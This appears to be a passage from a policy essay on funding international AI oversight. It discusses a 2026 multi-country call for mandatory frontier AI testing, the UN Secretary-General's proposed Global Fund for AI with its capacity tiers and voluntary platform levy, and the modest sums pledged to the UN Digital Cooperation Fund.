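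Other initiatives address what states should do but not how much each would have to contribute. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing would fall mostly on host states and their developers, but an oversight body would need a budget. At the end of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. China has signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

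The largest proposal with a stated budget would spread AI rather than make it safer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to give the poorest countries basic skills, data and computing power. Governments and philanthropists would contribute voluntarily, "based on their capacity to contribute". Guterres later set a target of $3 billion in a speech published by the United Nations. In July 2026 he was still preparing his recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

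The financing report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models, to identify who needs help. States could use the same tiers to decide who pays more into a safety fund. The report also suggests that technology platforms could voluntarily give between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. If those transactions were worth $1 trillion, an invented figure, this would raise $100 million to $500 million. If governments made this contribution compulsory for AI developers, it could cover much of the imaginary safety fund before any state had to pay, which is close to the order Caney recommends for climate costs.

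States have given far less. The UN relies on voluntary contributions to support its new 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. One channel for these contributions is a UN fund for digital projects. By March 2026, the fund had received commitments of $8.6 million for all its work, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Its listed donors include Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom.
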